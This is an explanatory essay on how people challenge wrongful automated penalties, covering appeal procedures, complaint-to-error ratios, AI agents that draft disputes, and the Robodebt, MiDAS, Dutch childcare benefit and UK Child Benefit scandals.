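Someone who has just lost the rent money will find it hard to spend an afternoon on an appeal. Suspending a penalty until somebody hears the dispute reduces the psychological burden and leaves people with the means to pursue their appeal. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, and Citron notes that courts have applied the same principle to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. But in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later.

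Suspension also makes delay a problem for the agency instead of the complainant. Under American law on credit card disputes, one of the examples Kaminski and Urban study, a cardholder who disputes a charge in time can withhold the amount while the card company investigates. The company has to finish within 90 days.

The main objection is that people who deserve the penalty will complain to gain time. For a single fine this is probably a modest problem. If postponing payment is worth $10 to a guilty worker, the chance of success needed to make disputing a $400 fine worthwhile falls only from 15% to 12.5%. People have more reason to stall when they would keep receiving a benefit, because six more months at $300 a month is $1,800. The agency can demand the money back from people who lose, but that threat will also frighten honest people who are unsure of winning. A deadline for the hearing helps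 with both problems, since less money builds up. Some penalties, such as suspending a dangerous driver's licence, should take effect immediately.

### One correction for everyone

American courts use a test from *Mathews* to decide how much procedure someone is due. They weigh what the person stands to lose and how many errors the extra procedure would prevent against what it would cost the government. Suppose the seasonal worker wants an expert to examine the program for $30,000. That expense is hard to justify over a $400 penalty alone, but if the program has made the same mistake 20,000 times at an average of $400, the total at stake is $8 million.

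Citron argues that courts should weigh costs and benefits across all the cases. The test made sense when people made the decisions, because requiring more procedure in one case meant paying for it in every later case. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), for example, the Supreme Court refused full hearings to nine suspended pupils partly because schools would then have had to hold them for every suspended pupil. But an expert needs to find a software fault only once, and after programmers correct it, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. A court that looks at one case therefore sees the whole cost of the expert but only a tiny fraction of the benefit.

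Correcting the code protects future claimants, but the 20,000 people who have already paid need a further remedy. A law could require an agency that loses one case to search its records for other people affected by the same fault and refund them all. The law would also have to stop the agency from ending the case by refunding only the person who complained. The other 19,999 would then face none of the three burdens, and wouldn't need to know they were wronged.

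The first complainant, however, still stands to recover $400, while the agency now stands to lose $8 million and will probably defend the case much harder. A group-wide remedy could therefore reduce the first complainant's chance of success unless someone helps with the case.

Class actions can supply that help. One person sues on behalf of everyone with the same grievance, and a lawyer who would never take a $60 claim may take 20,000 of them, worth a total of $1.2 million. In American class actions for money, members usually belong unless they opt out, so people who never opened the letter can still receive a refund. Automation should make such cases easier to bring. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who accused Walmart of discrimination, largely because many different managers had used their own discretion over pay and promotion. When a program applies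 one rule to everyone, its victims share the common question that the Walmart employees lacked. But many companies' contracts forbid customers to join class actions, and someone has to notice the pattern before a lawyer can sue.

Legislators' offices are one place to look for it. Members of the US House of Representatives do "casework", helping constituents who have trouble with federal agencies, and the House has a project to combine anonymised casework from different offices. If one in twenty of the 20,000 people wrote to their representative, each of the 435 offices would receive two or three letters, too few to seem unusual, but together the offices would have 1,000. If only a quarter of the offices joined the project, staff would still see about 250.

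How much the staff can learn depends on how offices record the letters. If one office calls the problem "benefits" and another calls it "overpayment", the staff may miss the pattern, and either label is broad enough to cover dozens of unrelated faults. Removing names protects constituents but makes it harder to go back and ask them for a payslip. Pooling makes better use of the complaints that arrive, which is useful when few people complain, but it doesn't make complaining any easier for people who never write to anyone.

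### An agent that checks every decision

The newest proposal is to give people an AI agent, a system that can carry out multi-step tasks for its user. The agent would read each official decision when it arrived, compare the figures with the user's payslips and bank records, look up the rule, and tell the user if something seemed wrong. It would then draft a challenge, attach the evidence, and send it once the user agreed. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) suggest that agents could do something similar in public services, by filling in forms and pursuing entitlements that people haven't claimed.

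Such an agent would reduce all three costs. The user wouldn't need to suspect an error, know the procedure or write to the agency. If the agent cut the user's time on a challenge from three hours to five minutes, the cost at $20 an hour would fall from $60 to $1.67. With a one-in-four chance of success, it would be worth disputing any penalty above about $7, compared with $240 before.

Cheaper information wouldn't cure the rational ignorance Downs described in voting. The voter in the earlier example could expect to gain only a tenth of a cent from being better informed. An agent could read every party's record for almost nothing, but the voter would still have to take in its summary, and a tenth of a cent pays for less than a fifth of a second of the voter's time. *C* can't fall far enough to matter because *p* hasn't changed. Voters who read the summary would have to do so for some other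 reason, such as interest.

Exposing the unlawful $5 parking charge took a resident $800 worth of time. If an agent studied the bylaws and the resident spent two minutes approving a complaint, the cost would be about 67 cents, and a 14% chance of getting the $5 back would justify it. The resident would then have a selfish reason to do work that benefits everybody, which few people would have had before.

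A good agent may improve the chance of success a little by finding evidence that the user would have missed. But it can't make a reviewer read that evidence or give the reviewer power to change the program. If hearing officers nearly always uphold the computer's decision, a well-drafted letter will usually fail too, and a surge of AI-written complaints could lower everyone's chances by leaving reviewers less time for each one. So agents make Citron's proposals for hearings more important, even though the agents would do much of the work of understanding a badly written notice.

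An overseer also learns less from complaints when they are cheap to make. If a complaint costs $1.67, a guilty worker has reason to dispute a $400 penalty whenever the chance of success is better than about 0.4%. Prendergast warned that everyone will complain when complaining is too easy, and at that cost nearly everyone would. An agent could make up for this by checking the payslips first and refusing to draft a challenge that contradicts them. Whether it did so would depend on its designers. A company that takes a share of every refund would want its agent to file any challenge with even a small chance of success.

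### Whose agent is better

Sharp and colleagues worry that agents will give the most help to the people who already cope best. They distinguish inequalities in whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Affluent people could buy premium agents to manage complicated bureaucratic procedures, and public services designed around agents could leave people without one worse off than they are now. An agent that reasons well can still do little more than give advice if it can't retrieve the user's payslips or the agency's records, and whoever controls those records decides which agents may use them. People with little other help would also depend most on their agents and suffer most from a bad one.

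An agent's quality matters more in some disputes than in others. Comparing twelve payslips with a penalty letter is easy, so a free agent might do it as well as an expensive one. Sharp and colleagues accept that a "good-enough" agent may be adequate for many basic tasks if the advantages of a better one taper off. Premium agents would have a bigger advantage where a rule applies only "where reasonable" and a persuasive argument can influence the reviewer, or where reviewers have time for only some of the complaints. Unequal agents could still benefit people who now have no help, as long as richer people's complaints didn't crowd theirs out.

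Governments could also provide agents themselves. Sharp and colleagues describe "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled to a useful agent, even if some people can buy better ones. They leave open whether the state should run a public agent or subsidise private ones. Governments have a mixed record of providing digital services, and relying on a single supplier could weaken competition and make it hard to switch to a better one.

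An agency that issues penalties would also have a conflict of interest if it ran the agent, because it would be paying for challenges to its own decisions. A small change in the settings could make the agent advise more people to accept their penalties, and few would notice because they would believe the penalties were correct. An ombudsman or a legal aid organisation would be a safer choice to run the agent. With users' permission, that body could also compare the letters that thousands of them had received and find a shared fault that none of them could see from their own letter.

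## How often wronged people complain

Several earlier examples assumed that 5% of wronged people complain. Much of the disagreement between the rival views depends on the real figure. If half of all wronged people complained, an agency would hear about a faulty program within days and have less need for audits. If only one in 2,000 did, a fault that wronged 500 people would probably produce no complaints.

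### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps. In "naming", people recognise that an experience has harmed them. In "blaming", they decide that somebody is at fault and that something might be done about it. In "claiming", they tell whoever they hold responsible and ask for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if the other side rejects any part of it.

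One example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Naming the injury meant coming to see this as a disease, blaming meant holding the employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible, and claiming meant asking for compensation.

For an automated penalty, it helps to split naming in two. A pensioner whose monthly payment falls by $9 may not notice. A driver who gets a speeding fine will notice, but may assume the camera was right. The number of complaints from wronged people is then a product:

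complaints = decisions × error rate × share who notice × share of those who see the error × share of those who know whom to blame × share of those who think complaining is worth the trouble

Suppose a program makes ten million decisions and 2% of them are wrong, so it wrongs 200,000 people. If half of them notice, 100,000 remain. If 40% of those recognise the error, 40,000 remain. If half of those know whom to blame, 20,000 remain. If a fifth of those think complaining is worth the trouble, 4,000 people complain, which is 10% of the people who recognised the error and 2% of the people the program wronged.

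If the agency simplified its appeal form until everyone who knew whom to blame complained, it would receive 20,000 complaints, five times as many as before, but the other 180,000 wronged people would still not complain.

Felstiner and colleagues suspected that reforms confined to the last step could even worsen inequality, because they help people who have already reached it. Suppose the program wrongs 10,000 homeowners and 10,000 recent immigrants. Half of the homeowners know that the decision was wrong and whom to blame, but only a tenth of the immigrants do. If a simpler form raises the complaint rate among those who know from 10% to 40%, complaints rise from 500 to 2,000 for homeowners and from 100 to 400 for immigrants. The ratio is still five to one, but the gap has grown from 400 complaints to 1,600.

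People don't always take the steps in order, according to Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, which draws on 572 articles that use or cite the framework. For example, someone may dispute a penalty only to get more time to pay, then discover while looking for payslips that the penalty was wrong. Multiplying the shares is still a useful way to count where people drop out, but an agency that changes one share may change the others too.

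Felstiner and colleagues believed that most people drop out early, either because they never see the experience as an injury or because they grumble to friends but not to whoever is responsible. This is hard to check, because asking people about their symptoms may prompt them to notice an illness. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, add that even a well-designed survey will miss many injuries that people never perceived. A survey that asks people whether they had a problem and what they did about it therefore leaves out those who never saw one, so its complaint rate will usually overstate how often wronged people complain.

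Documents can sometimes solve this problem. Felstiner and colleagues point out that a researcher could identify house buyers with unfair loans by reading their contracts, whether or not the buyers had noticed the unfairness. Researchers could use an agency's records of its automated decisions in the same way, if the agency gave them access.

### Violations behind each complaint

Some of the best evidence comes from labour law, where researchers can estimate, without relying on complaints, how often employers break the rules. The decision-makers in these studies are mostly private employers, although the complaints often go to a government agency.

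Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, surveyed American retail and food service workers and found that 38% had experienced a violation of labour standards, and 31% a serious one involving the minimum wage, overtime or unpaid time. Of the workers with violations, 26.5% complained to somebody, usually a manager, but only 1.4% reported the violation to a state or federal agency.

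Weil and colleagues link the silence to fear of retaliation, and found that workers with a union were about eight times as likely to complain to the government as those without one. Other differences between workplaces may account for some of that gap, but a union can explain workers' rights and help them file. Few people who receive a benefit penalty have such help. The agency can't sack them, though some may worry that a complaint will make it look more closely at the rest of their file.

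The people most at risk may be especially unlikely to complain. Alexander and Prasad (2014), in *Bottom-Up Workplace Law Enforcement*, analysed a survey of 4,387 low-wage workers in the three largest American cities. They concluded that the workers most vulnerable to violations often lack the legal knowledge and the incentive to enforce their rights.

Complaint rates also differ greatly between industries. In *A Roadmap for Strategic Enforcement*, Galvin, Round and Fine (2020) used a federal survey of workers to estimate minimum wage violations in San Francisco from 2005 to 2018, and compared them with the complaints that the city's labour office received. There were about 16 estimated violations for every complaint in clothing and textile manufacturing, 30 in restaurants and bars, 293 in food manufacturing, and 1,327 in private households, which employ many nannies and cleaners. Public administration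 had 655, so government employers were not obviously better than private ones.

An overseer who relied on complaints to find violations would have misjudged some industries. Food manufacturers drew only 5 complaints for every 10,000 workers, compared with 27 in repair and maintenance. But food manufacturers had an estimated 1,471 violations for every 10,000 workers, nearly three times the 526 in repair and maintenance.

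Galvin and colleagues observe that industries with many violations and few complaints tend to employ a lot of women and immigrants, while those with more complaints than their violations would suggest employ more men and have historically been more unionised. They do not claim to know why workers in some industries make so few complaints. Their ratios of violations to complaints are rough. Some workers complained to state or federal agencies instead, which makes the ratios too high, but survey errors probably led the researchers to underestimate violations, which makes them too low.

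They borrowed their method from a 2005 article by David Weil and Amanda Pyles, who found little overlap between the American industries with the most complaints and those with the most violations. In *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement*, Weil reports that his two studies with Pyles found no correlation between overtime violations and complaint rates across industries. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* covers workplace safety law as well as wages, and also finds that compliance explains relatively little of the variation in complaints.

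This variation between industries is a bigger problem for fire-alarm oversight than a low complaint rate. If every industry had 100 violations for each complaint, complaints would still lead inspectors to the right industries. But the ratio ranges from 16 to 1,327, so complaints may mostly show where workers feel able to speak. About three-quarters of the US Labor Department's wage investigations in 2008 began with a complaint.

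Two studies suggest that complaints about public bodies are similarly uneven. People who complained about the police in Chicago generally had to sign a sworn affidavit before investigators would pursue the case. In *Going the Extra Mile*, the economist Bocar Ba found that they were less likely to sign if they lived farther from the office that took the affidavits. A longer journey was enough to stop some people who had already contacted the authorities to complain.

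Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg studied reports of problems such as fallen trees in New York, in *Quantifying Spatial Under-Reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*. Nobody has a list of the fallen trees that residents fail to report, so they used duplicate reports. Once one resident has reported a tree, the city knows it is there, and the speed at which other people report the same tree indicates how readily residents of that neighbourhood report problems. They found substantial differences between neighbourhoods, partly along social and economic lines. The method relies on many people walking past the same tree, so it would be hard to apply to penalty letters, which usually have one reader each.

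### Denied claims and disputed videos

Private health insurers make more decisions than most public agencies. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace. In 2024 the insurers denied about 85 million claims for in-network treatment. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3%. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials and reversed about a third.

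Nobody knows how many of the 85 million denials were wrong, so we can't conclude that 99.7% of wronged patients said nothing. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. Some claims count as denials even though the provider sent a new claim and the insurer paid it.

A third of the appeals, or roughly 89,000, succeeded. About one wronged patient in ten won a reversal if 1% of the denials were wrong, but only about one in 190 did if 20% were wrong. KFF's figures are compatible with either error rate.

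KFF's 2023 survey found a much higher rate. One in ten insured adults who reported a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the survey counted people instead of claims and included only problems that people had noticed. It also found that only 40% of people believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

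YouTube, another private decision-maker, runs a system closer to automated enforcement. Its Content ID program compares uploaded videos with recordings that rights holders have registered. When it finds a match, it takes the action the rights holder chose in advance, usually redirecting the video's advertising revenue to the rights holder. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, uploaders disputed 12.8 million of that year's 2.5 billion claims, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes. Only 10,698 claims reached the last stage, where the rights holder must sue or drop the claim.

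Uploaders object much more often when somebody uses YouTube's public web form to have a video removed. They challenged 9.9% of those removals in 2025. They had more to lose, since a removal takes away the video and not just its revenue. But the requests were also less trustworthy, and YouTube's reviewers thought more than 6% of them probably made false claims of ownership.

TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13% of the Content ID claims that rights holders made manually, but only 0.54% of the automated ones. TorrentFreak suggests that human intervention triggers more complaints. Perhaps people are slower to doubt a computer, or the manual claims were wrong more often. The dispute rates alone can't show which explanation is right, because they depend on both how often claims are wrong and how readily uploaders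 object.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Officials sometimes point out that tribunals overturn very few of their decisions, while critics point out that tribunals overturn most of the decisions people challenge. Both can be right, and neither figure is the error rate. Imagine two agencies that each make ten million automated decisions:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 20% |
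| People wronged | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share of wronged people who appeal | 2% | 0.2% |
| Justified appeals | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Groundless appeals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% |

Agency A and Agency B each receive 5,000 appeals and reverse 4,000 decisions. Agency B has wronged ten times as many people as Agency A, but its victims complain a tenth as often, so the appeal statistics are identical.

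Let *e* be the error rate, *c* the share of wronged people who appeal, and *d* the share of everyone else who appeals. If reviewers always reach the right answer, the reversal rate is

*e* × *c* / (*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *d*)

The 4,000 reversals show that *e* × *c* is 0.04%, but not what *e* and *c* are separately. At least 0.04% of the decisions must have been wrong, and the error rate would be that low only if every wronged person had appealed.

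Changes in the reversal rate are hard to interpret for the same reason. If AI tools make appeals easier and Agency A now receives 20,000 justified appeals and 30,000 groundless ones, its reversal rate falls from 80% to 40%. A minister might announce that decisions had improved, even though the agency's program is as faulty as before.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and the rules for counting a win can affect success rates as much as the merits do. On YouTube, the rights holder who made the claim is the first to review a dispute. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claim expires if they don't respond within 30 days. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* counts such disputes as resolved in the uploader's favour. In one small study, rights holders explicitly gave way in 8 of 29 disputes and let their claims expire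 in the other 21. The 67% success rate therefore partly reflects how often rights holders fail to respond. Insurers, by contrast, reverse a denial only when they decide to. So the gap between YouTube's 67% and the insurers' rate of about a third isn't evidence that a YouTube claim is more likely to be wrong than a denied medical bill.

In *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) measured errors separately by uploading test videos whose copyright status they already knew. Of these, 790 used recordings of old classical music that YouTube's policies exclude from Content ID claims. Content ID still produced claims against 359 of those 790 videos, or 45%.

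Content ID identified the right composition in about 93% of its claims against these videos, but matched it to the wrong recording. Other errors came from information that rights holders had supplied. The database listed one piece by Joseph Haydn, more than 200 years old, as the work of Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. YouTube doesn't require rights holders to enter the date when a copyright expires. It relies mainly on fire-alarm oversight to correct such mistakes, with uploaders disputing wrong claims, but uploaders dispute about one claim in 200.

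The 45% is the share of free classical recordings in the audit that Content ID wrongly claimed. The share of all YouTube claims that are wrong could be much lower. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 uploads contain free classical music of this kind, and Content ID claims 9 of them. Suppose it also claims 536 of the other 980, about the rate at which it claimed copyrighted recordings in the audit, and that all 536 claims are correct. Fewer than 2% of its claims would then be wrong. But people who post these classical recordings would still face a false claim nearly half the time, and nobody could have guessed this from a dispute rate of 0.51%.

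The audit also found that Content ID failed to claim 1,814 of 4,000 copyrighted recordings. It caught about 90% of those from major record labels but only around half of the rest. Some small labels may have chosen not to register their music, while others may have wanted the protection but been unable to get it. Those labels would have to find the videos themselves before they could complain.

### Harms too small to pursue

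People who understand an error may still have no reason to complain about it. In the earlier example, a challenge was worthwhile only for penalties above $240, so if a program wrongly took $200 from everyone in the country, nobody would have a selfish reason to object.

Complaints can therefore make a small number of large losses look worse than a large number of small ones. Suppose one fault takes $400 from each of 5,000 people and another takes $10 from each of 200,000. Each costs the public $2 million. If 2% of the first group and 0.01% of the second complain, the agency receives 100 complaints about the first fault and 20 about the second. If the second fault spread to 800,000 people and took $8 million, it would still produce only 80 complaints.

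Content ID seems to work on a similar scale. Google reported that it had paid rights holders more than $9 billion by the end of 2022, and TorrentFreak puts the total at over $12 billion by the end of 2024. The system issued roughly four billion claims in those two years, so the additional $3 billion or so works out to about 75 cents per new claim. This average is crude because older claims kept earning money and a popular video presumably earns far more than most. But an uploader who values an hour at $20 could justify spending only a little over two minutes on a 75-cent dispute, even if it was certain to succeed.

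A dishonest claimant can exploit how rarely uploaders dispute claims. Someone who falsely claimed a million videos at 75 cents each would collect $750,000. If uploaders disputed 0.51% of the claims and won every time, the claimant would lose less than $4,000 of it. A penalty for false claims could deter this, but somebody would first have to notice that the same claimant kept losing.

The few people who complain about a $10 loss must have some motive besides the money, such as anger or principle, and they may have little else in common with the other victims. Small losses are also easier to miss. Class actions and AI agents make small sums easier to pursue, but only if someone notices the error.

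### Setting an audit beside the complaints

To find out how often wronged people complain, a researcher needs a random audit and a complaint record from the same system. The earlier audit example found 60 errors in 3,000 files, which implies an error rate between 1.5% and 2.5%. If the agency made ten million decisions, it probably wronged between 150,000 and 250,000 people. If its records show 4,000 justified reversals, between 1.6% and 2.7% of wronged people appealed successfully. This estimate is fairly precise for a modest amount of work because the agency already has a complete count of its reversals and needs to estimate only the errors.

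The auditors could also interview the 60 wronged people to find out at which step they dropped out. Before telling each person that the decision was wrong, they would have to ask whether the person had noticed it and believed it. The answers would be only rough, since if half of the 60 had noticed, the true share could be from about 37% to 63%. But the agency would have some idea whether to work on its letters or on its appeal form. To learn which groups stay silent, it would need enough audited files to estimate an error rate for each group.

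None of the available studies quite measures how often wronged people complain. Galvin and colleagues had data on both violations and complaints, but they estimated the violations from a general survey and could not count complaints to other agencies. Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded their own test videos, so they couldn't measure how often ordinary uploaders dispute a wrongful claim. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals had a random audit and a record of appeals for the same decisions, but its reviewers missed too many mistakes for a reliable error rate.

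Complaint figures from insurers and YouTube are a poor substitute for a public agency's own. A patient's doctor may resubmit a denied claim without the patient doing anything, and an uploader may lose less than a dollar. Someone who loses a month's benefit has a much stronger reason to complain, but may also depend on the agency for next month's payment. It isn't obvious which of these differences matters most, or whether people complain more often about public decisions than private ones.

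An agency could also estimate the complaint rate each time it corrects a fault. If it discovers that a program wrongly penalised 20,000 people and searches its records to identify them all, it can count how many had already complained. That share would probably be higher than the rate for faults in general, because agencies are more likely to discover the faults that people complain about.

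## Who exposed four faulty enforcement systems

A faulty program can draw thousands of complaints and keep running if nobody notices that the complaints share a cause. Victims seldom see more than their own case. A legal-aid lawyer, tribunal member, ombudsman, legislator or journalist may see enough cases to recognise a pattern, but that achieves little unless somebody can make the agency act on it.

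Inquiries, court cases and audits have established much about how this happened in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Computers issued accusations themselves in Australia and Michigan, but in the Dutch and British cases they mostly picked out people for officials to pursue, so those two are automated enforcement only in a loose sense.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same mistake with real people that the program made with the imaginary seasonal worker when it treated one good month as typical. The Department of Human Services developed and began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme used annual tax data to calculate what people had earned each fortnight and issued debt notices automatically (The New Daily, 2023).

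Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The person then appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while claiming.

A Federal Court judge later found that the government had raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. According to The New Daily (2024), the government illegally took A$730 million. The recipients were the first to complain, and some were sure the government was wrong, including Katherine Prygodicz, a schoolteacher who lost her entire tax refund and recalled, "I knew I was innocent."

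Recipients who appealed could reach the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews welfare decisions. Its members began to question the legal basis for averaging in 2016. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful, as a minister recounts in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. This was close to an ideal fire alarm, because a legal expert had examined a concrete case and sent written reasons to the department responsible.

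The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The Canberra Times reports the royal commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and carried on averaging. It could do this because a ruling at the tribunal's first tier settled only the case in question. The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish the decisions, so the next person to receive a debt notice could not learn that someone had already beaten an identical one. An appeal would have gone to the second tier, where decisions were public, so the department could have removed the doubt by winning but risked a public loss.

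Accepting defeat also cost the government little. The minister said that the royal commission had counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging. If the debts averaged A$2,000, giving up all 424 would have cost about A$850,000, a little over 0.1 per cent of what the scheme took. The minister's party had replaced the government responsible, so the minister had reason to dwell on its failings, but the count came from the commission.

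A further 114 decisions accepted averaging, which gave the department some support, but the commissioner found that these, unlike Carney's, were made without considering the relevant law. Even with those decisions counted in its favour, the department had lost nearly four in five cases across the two counts.

Some officials may not have known this. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read the key 2017 ruling, and that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is fewer than three decisions per person per month. The staff had other work, but one or two of them could have kept a tally.

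The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 without settling whether averaging was lawful, and the royal commission later found that officials had misled the office. Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid eventually forced the government to address the question by taking test cases to the Federal Court. The government cancelled the first client's debt, which left the court with little to decide. The lawyers brought a second case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt in that case was unlawful. It stopped relying on averaging alone that month, two years and eight months after Carney's first decision.

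The Australian Government refunded the money and in November 2020 agreed to pay a further A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. It has accepted, at least in principle, all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations, and in its response it cited serious failings in the checks that should have stopped the scheme much earlier. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined in June 2024 to investigate, but later reversed that decision. Its process had ended by March 2026, when the MP Kate Chaney (2026) argued that nothing now justified keeping one chapter of the royal commission's report sealed. She also called for a law governing automated decisions in the public service.

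### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraudulent benefit claims. By August 2015 the system had wrongly accused at least 20,000 people of fraud, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the system's findings and that large penalties had been added automatically, as Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports. The agency collected the money from people's pay and tax refunds.

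The first complaints were appeals by the accused, and those who managed to appeal nearly always won. The state auditor reported in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals had upheld the finding of fraud. Open Minds calls the other 92% an error rate, but it is a reversal rate. The error rate turned out to be similar. When the agency reviewed 22,427 accusations that the computer had made alone, it threw out about 93%. Even without that review, losing nine in ten appeals gave the agency ample reason to check a few hundred files.

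Many of the accused never appealed. In April 2016 the auditor found that the agency had failed in 2014 to give people proper notice of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time. The agency had therefore disabled the fire alarm that appeals provide, and the low number of appeals could be mistaken for acceptance of the accusations.

Lawyers who represented unemployed workers noticed that clients with quite different histories had received near-identical accusations, and in 2015 they began to challenge the system as a whole. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases by itself that August, after about 22 months. The auditor's reports, which confirmed the lawyers' case, came out at least six months later.

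One of the lawsuits, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, lasted much longer than the faulty system. Reaching a settlement took seven years and two significant court decisions, according to the State of Michigan (2022). The state resisted paying damages until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against it in the summer of 2022. A judge gave final approval to the $20 million settlement in January 2024. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 3,000 plaintiffs would get back more than the agency had falsely claimed from them.

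The 3,000 people in the settlement receive an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees, but they are only about 15% of the 20,000 wrongly accused. Michigan Public (2022) explains that the settlement covered only people whose money the agency first took on or after a cut-off date. That date followed from a state law that gave people six months to give notice of such a claim. The agency separately refunded money to others, but they had no share in the damages. People who took longest to discover what was happening were therefore likely to recover the least.

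### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

Unlike the Australian recipients, who won their cases without changing anything, Dutch parents mostly lost theirs. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019 and ordered them to repay childcare benefits. Sometimes a tiny mistake meant they had to repay everything they had ever received. A widely used estimate is 26,000 parents.

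A computer model selected some of the parents for scrutiny, and officials treated dual nationality as a reason for suspicion. But most of the damage came from a legal rule. As officials read it, a parent who had failed to pay part of their own contribution, or could not document it, had to return the whole benefit. With a perfect model, officials would have accused fewer honest parents, but the rule would have stayed in place.

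One couple's debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while the other Dutch News article, from the same month, puts the number at over 1,600. Neither count shows how many of those children would have stayed at home if the tax office had not pursued their parents.

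The parents objected, but often did not know what to contest because the tax office had stopped their benefits without giving reasons (NL Times, 2020). If they went to court, the judges generally upheld the demand. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, kept to the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Losing in court did more damage than if the parents had stayed silent, because each time the judges assured the tax office that it was applying the law correctly.

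A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that many of the accused parents had used the same childcare agency. The National Ombudsman examined 232 of these cases in 2017 and recommended compensation, which the government did not pay at the time. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL published what officials had not told parliament. The Council of State changed its position more than two years after the ombudsman's report.

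Parliament's own investigating committee concluded in 2020 that parliament, ministers, civil servants and judges had all played a part in leaving parents powerless, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). A later, wider inquiry into anti-fraud policy published its findings in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), whose title means "blind to people and the law". NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people* (2024) summarises the report as finding that the hunt for fraud continued for years largely unnoticed because the political climate had become so harsh.

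This shows that the fire-alarm model can fail even when many people complain, because McCubbins and Schwartz defined a violation as a departure from what the legislature wanted. Dutch legislators had wanted a crackdown on benefit fraud, and at first the complaints must have seemed like evidence that they were getting one. Reinier van Zutphen, the National Ombudsman, told the inquiry that "the government sees the citizen as a fraudster" (NL Times, *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*, 2023). The Council of State criticised the government at the same hearings, even though the council's own judges had upheld the demands for years.

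The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and by 2025 it had recognised about 40,000, many more than the early estimate. Reuniting families has been slower. By early 2024, 722 families had asked for help getting their children back or seeing them more. Thirty had obtained longer visits, and in 23 cases the children had returned home.

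### Travel records and Child Benefit

The British case lasted about three months. In August 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, began stopping Child Benefit for people who seemed to have moved abroad. The Home Office compared claimants with airline passenger records and identified those who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks. It had warned HMRC that the records could not establish where anyone lived. The records showed who had intended to fly, so a family that turned back when their child had a seizure at the departure gate was counted as having left, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. They also missed the return of anyone who flew out and came home by ferry or train.

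HMRC had known about these gaps and guarded against them in a pilot the year before. Experienced staff first checked payroll records and dropped anybody who still had a job in Britain. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that HMRC moved this check to the end of the process because it was using temporary staff, who would have found it too difficult. Officials made the change at a workshop, without formally assessing the risk. They also sent people who had travelled to most European countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, instead of a six-page letter.

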